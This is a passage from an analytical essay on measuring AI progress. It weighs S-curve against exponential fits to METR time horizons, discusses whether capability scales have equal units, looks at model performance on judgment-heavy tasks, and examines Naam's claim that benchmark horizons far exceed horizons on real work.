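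where γ is the ceiling and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, and its average squared error was about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential curve.

That comparison favours the S-curve because it has three adjustable constants to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues judged both curves on the data used to fit them. They also fitted the raw horizons, so the longest ones dominated the result. METR fits the logarithms, so a 10% error counts equally for short and long horizons. A curve fitted on one of these scales will usually do worse than its rival when the two are compared on the other.

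Later models provide a better test, and they show that this particular S-curve was wrong. An S-curve of this kind is steepest at half its ceiling. With the steepest point in June 2025, when the best horizon was roughly an hour and a half, the ceiling would be about three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview published a month before the paper. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of METR's range was 5.3 hours.

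Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that the product of several S-curves that start one after another can look exponential for a long time. Each new technique takes over as the last one levels off, and growth stops only when no new technique arrives. In their fit, progress in base models was fastest in November 2024, and progress in reasoning would be fastest in June 2026.

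METR's November report shows no sign of the slowdown that should have followed, but a later slowdown remains possible. An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would differ from an exponential by less than 3% at a horizon of 27 hours, far too little for METR's data to detect. Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. They are right about the fragility, because the data can rule out a low ceiling but not a high one.

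### What "faster" means without equal units

All these arguments about speed assume that a given number of points or doublings always represents the same amount of improvement. Many useful scales don't work this way. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, a higher number means that one mineral can scratch another, but the step from 9 to 10 is far larger than the step from 8 to 9. Psychologists have long disputed whether IQ points are equal units.

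Critics of AI scales argue that capability can't be measured in equal units. Test results can show which of two models is better, but researchers have to add an assumption to say how much better, and different assumptions give different answers.

ECI assumes a particular shape for the curve that links ability to scores. In the example with models A, B and C, each model was 2.2 units above the one before, which looks like steady progress. If the hard test has a discrimination of 2 instead of 1, the same scores put C only 1.1 units above B, and progress seems to have halved. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's discrimination, or slope, from the data, which helps, but it can do so only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic S-shape. Another reasonable shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

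Time horizons avoid this problem in one sense, because an hour is a fixed unit, but it is hard to convert hours into capability. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart, the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Measured in hours, that was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, but measured in doublings it was about a fifth of the advance from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5's 5 hours. Few people would accept the first description, but choosing the second means judging that each doubling should count as an equal gain in capability.

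The time people need may grow very quickly as problems get harder. A mathematician might solve a simple puzzle in a minute and a research problem in a working year, which is about 120,000 times as long, but it would be odd to say that the research problem takes 120,000 times as much ability. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, the horizon of a model that improves by equal steps will grow exponentially, and that growth would reflect how human time increases with difficulty as much as how AI improves.

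One reply is that hours have a practical meaning because employers pay for work by the hour. A model that can take over a 10-hour task instead of a 5-hour one saves twice as much labour per task. This argument works only for someone who defines capability as labour saved. Even then, a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. It doesn't measure how much of a company's work consists of such tasks or how much checking they need.

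The way to test a claim about progress is to ask whether it would still be true if someone stretched or squeezed the scale while keeping every model in the same order:

| Claim | True on every such scale? |
|---|---|
| The new model is more capable than the old one | Yes |
| An open model matched last year's best model after eight months | Yes |
| Models reached a given score earlier than forecasters expected | Yes |
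| One company covered the same range in half the time another took | Yes |
| The best models improved twice as fast in 2026 as in 2024 | No |
| The latest release was a bigger leap than the one before | No |
| Progress is linear, exponential or S-shaped | No |

The claims that still hold when the scale changes compare dates at which models passed the same level, or cover the same range twice. They include Todd's finding that AI beat most forecasts and the finding that published studies test models several months behind the best. The other claims compare improvements at different levels, and the size of each improvement depends on the scale. For example, an S-curve measured in hours speeds up and then slows down, but the same curve measured in doublings slows down from the start, so the date of its midpoint depends on the axis as much as on the technology.

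The objection is weaker when the pace changes suddenly. Suppose the best models were gaining 8 points a year when they reached 130 on some scale, then immediately began gaining 15. Stretching that part of the scale twofold would change these rates to 16 and 30, so their ratio would stay the same. A smooth change of scale can turn a gradual acceleration into steady progress, but it can't remove a sharp bend. The bend that Epoch AI found in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a curve that steepens slowly over several years.

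A bend can still come from the scale if it falls where two sets of tests join. METR's original collection joined 66 very short software tasks to longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, horizons would seem to grow faster once models had mastered the short ones. ECI could have a similar join, because many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no such join, showed no bend. This fits the explanation, but the benchmark's restricted format could also be the reason, and the lack of early data makes the result weak evidence. Running a wide range of old and new models on one large collection of tasks would help show whether the bend comes from the scale.

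### Tasks that need judgment

A scale covers only the tasks it includes. METR scored all its original tasks automatically, and a model can do well on such tasks without doing equally well on work whose quality is hard to define. The November update therefore added more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that on coding and optimisation, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who were tested, and that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

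Models remain weaker at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results show a gap between kinds of work, but not whether it is widening or closing. "Useful" is an all-or-nothing standard, so the designs could have improved a great deal from one model to the next while the number of useful ones stayed at zero. Epoch AI's own trial, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), has the same limitation. Six models attempted real tasks from the organisation's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of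 the six had the highest ECI scores of any model, so a high score evidently did not guarantee acceptable work. Repeating the trial with older models might still have shown large gains over time.

### How long the horizon is on real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs on their internal research tasks with time horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores. The extrapolated horizon for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

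The size of the gap depends heavily on what is compared. When Naam compared each company's internal figure with the extrapolated horizon for the same model, at 80% success, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The larger ratios compare the companies' models with an estimate for the best model anywhere. That estimate also looks too high to represent METR's results. Naam's comparisons mostly use 80% success, while METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50%. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, as in the earlier example, METR's figure corresponds to about five and a half hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Much of Naam's criticism applies to the extrapolation rather than to METR's measurements.

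Among the objections that Naam lists is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the model lacks access to a file or nobody has specified the result. This matters far more for an 80% horizon than for a 50% one. Take the model with a one-hour horizon and suppose that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must now succeed on 94% of the possible ones:

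| | No impossible tasks | 15% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The model is equally capable in both columns, but its 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its length. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. A few faulty tasks could therefore account for much of Naam's ratios, but probably not all, because the trials at METR and Epoch AI and the low scores on private company code described earlier also suggest that models do worse on real work.

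The size of this ratio matters less for measuring progress than whether it changes. If models' horizon on real work were always a thirtieth of their horizon on METR's tasks, both would double at the same rate. Naam argues that the rates differ, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that holds up over a longer period, it would be a serious problem for predictions of when AI will take over research that rely on METR's trend.

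Four months is a short time, though, and the tasks may have changed. Researchers tend to give better models harder work, which can keep success rates down even as the models improve. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. A company could make its tests both consistent and realistic by saving a sample of its real tasks, with their original files and instructions, and running each new model on it.
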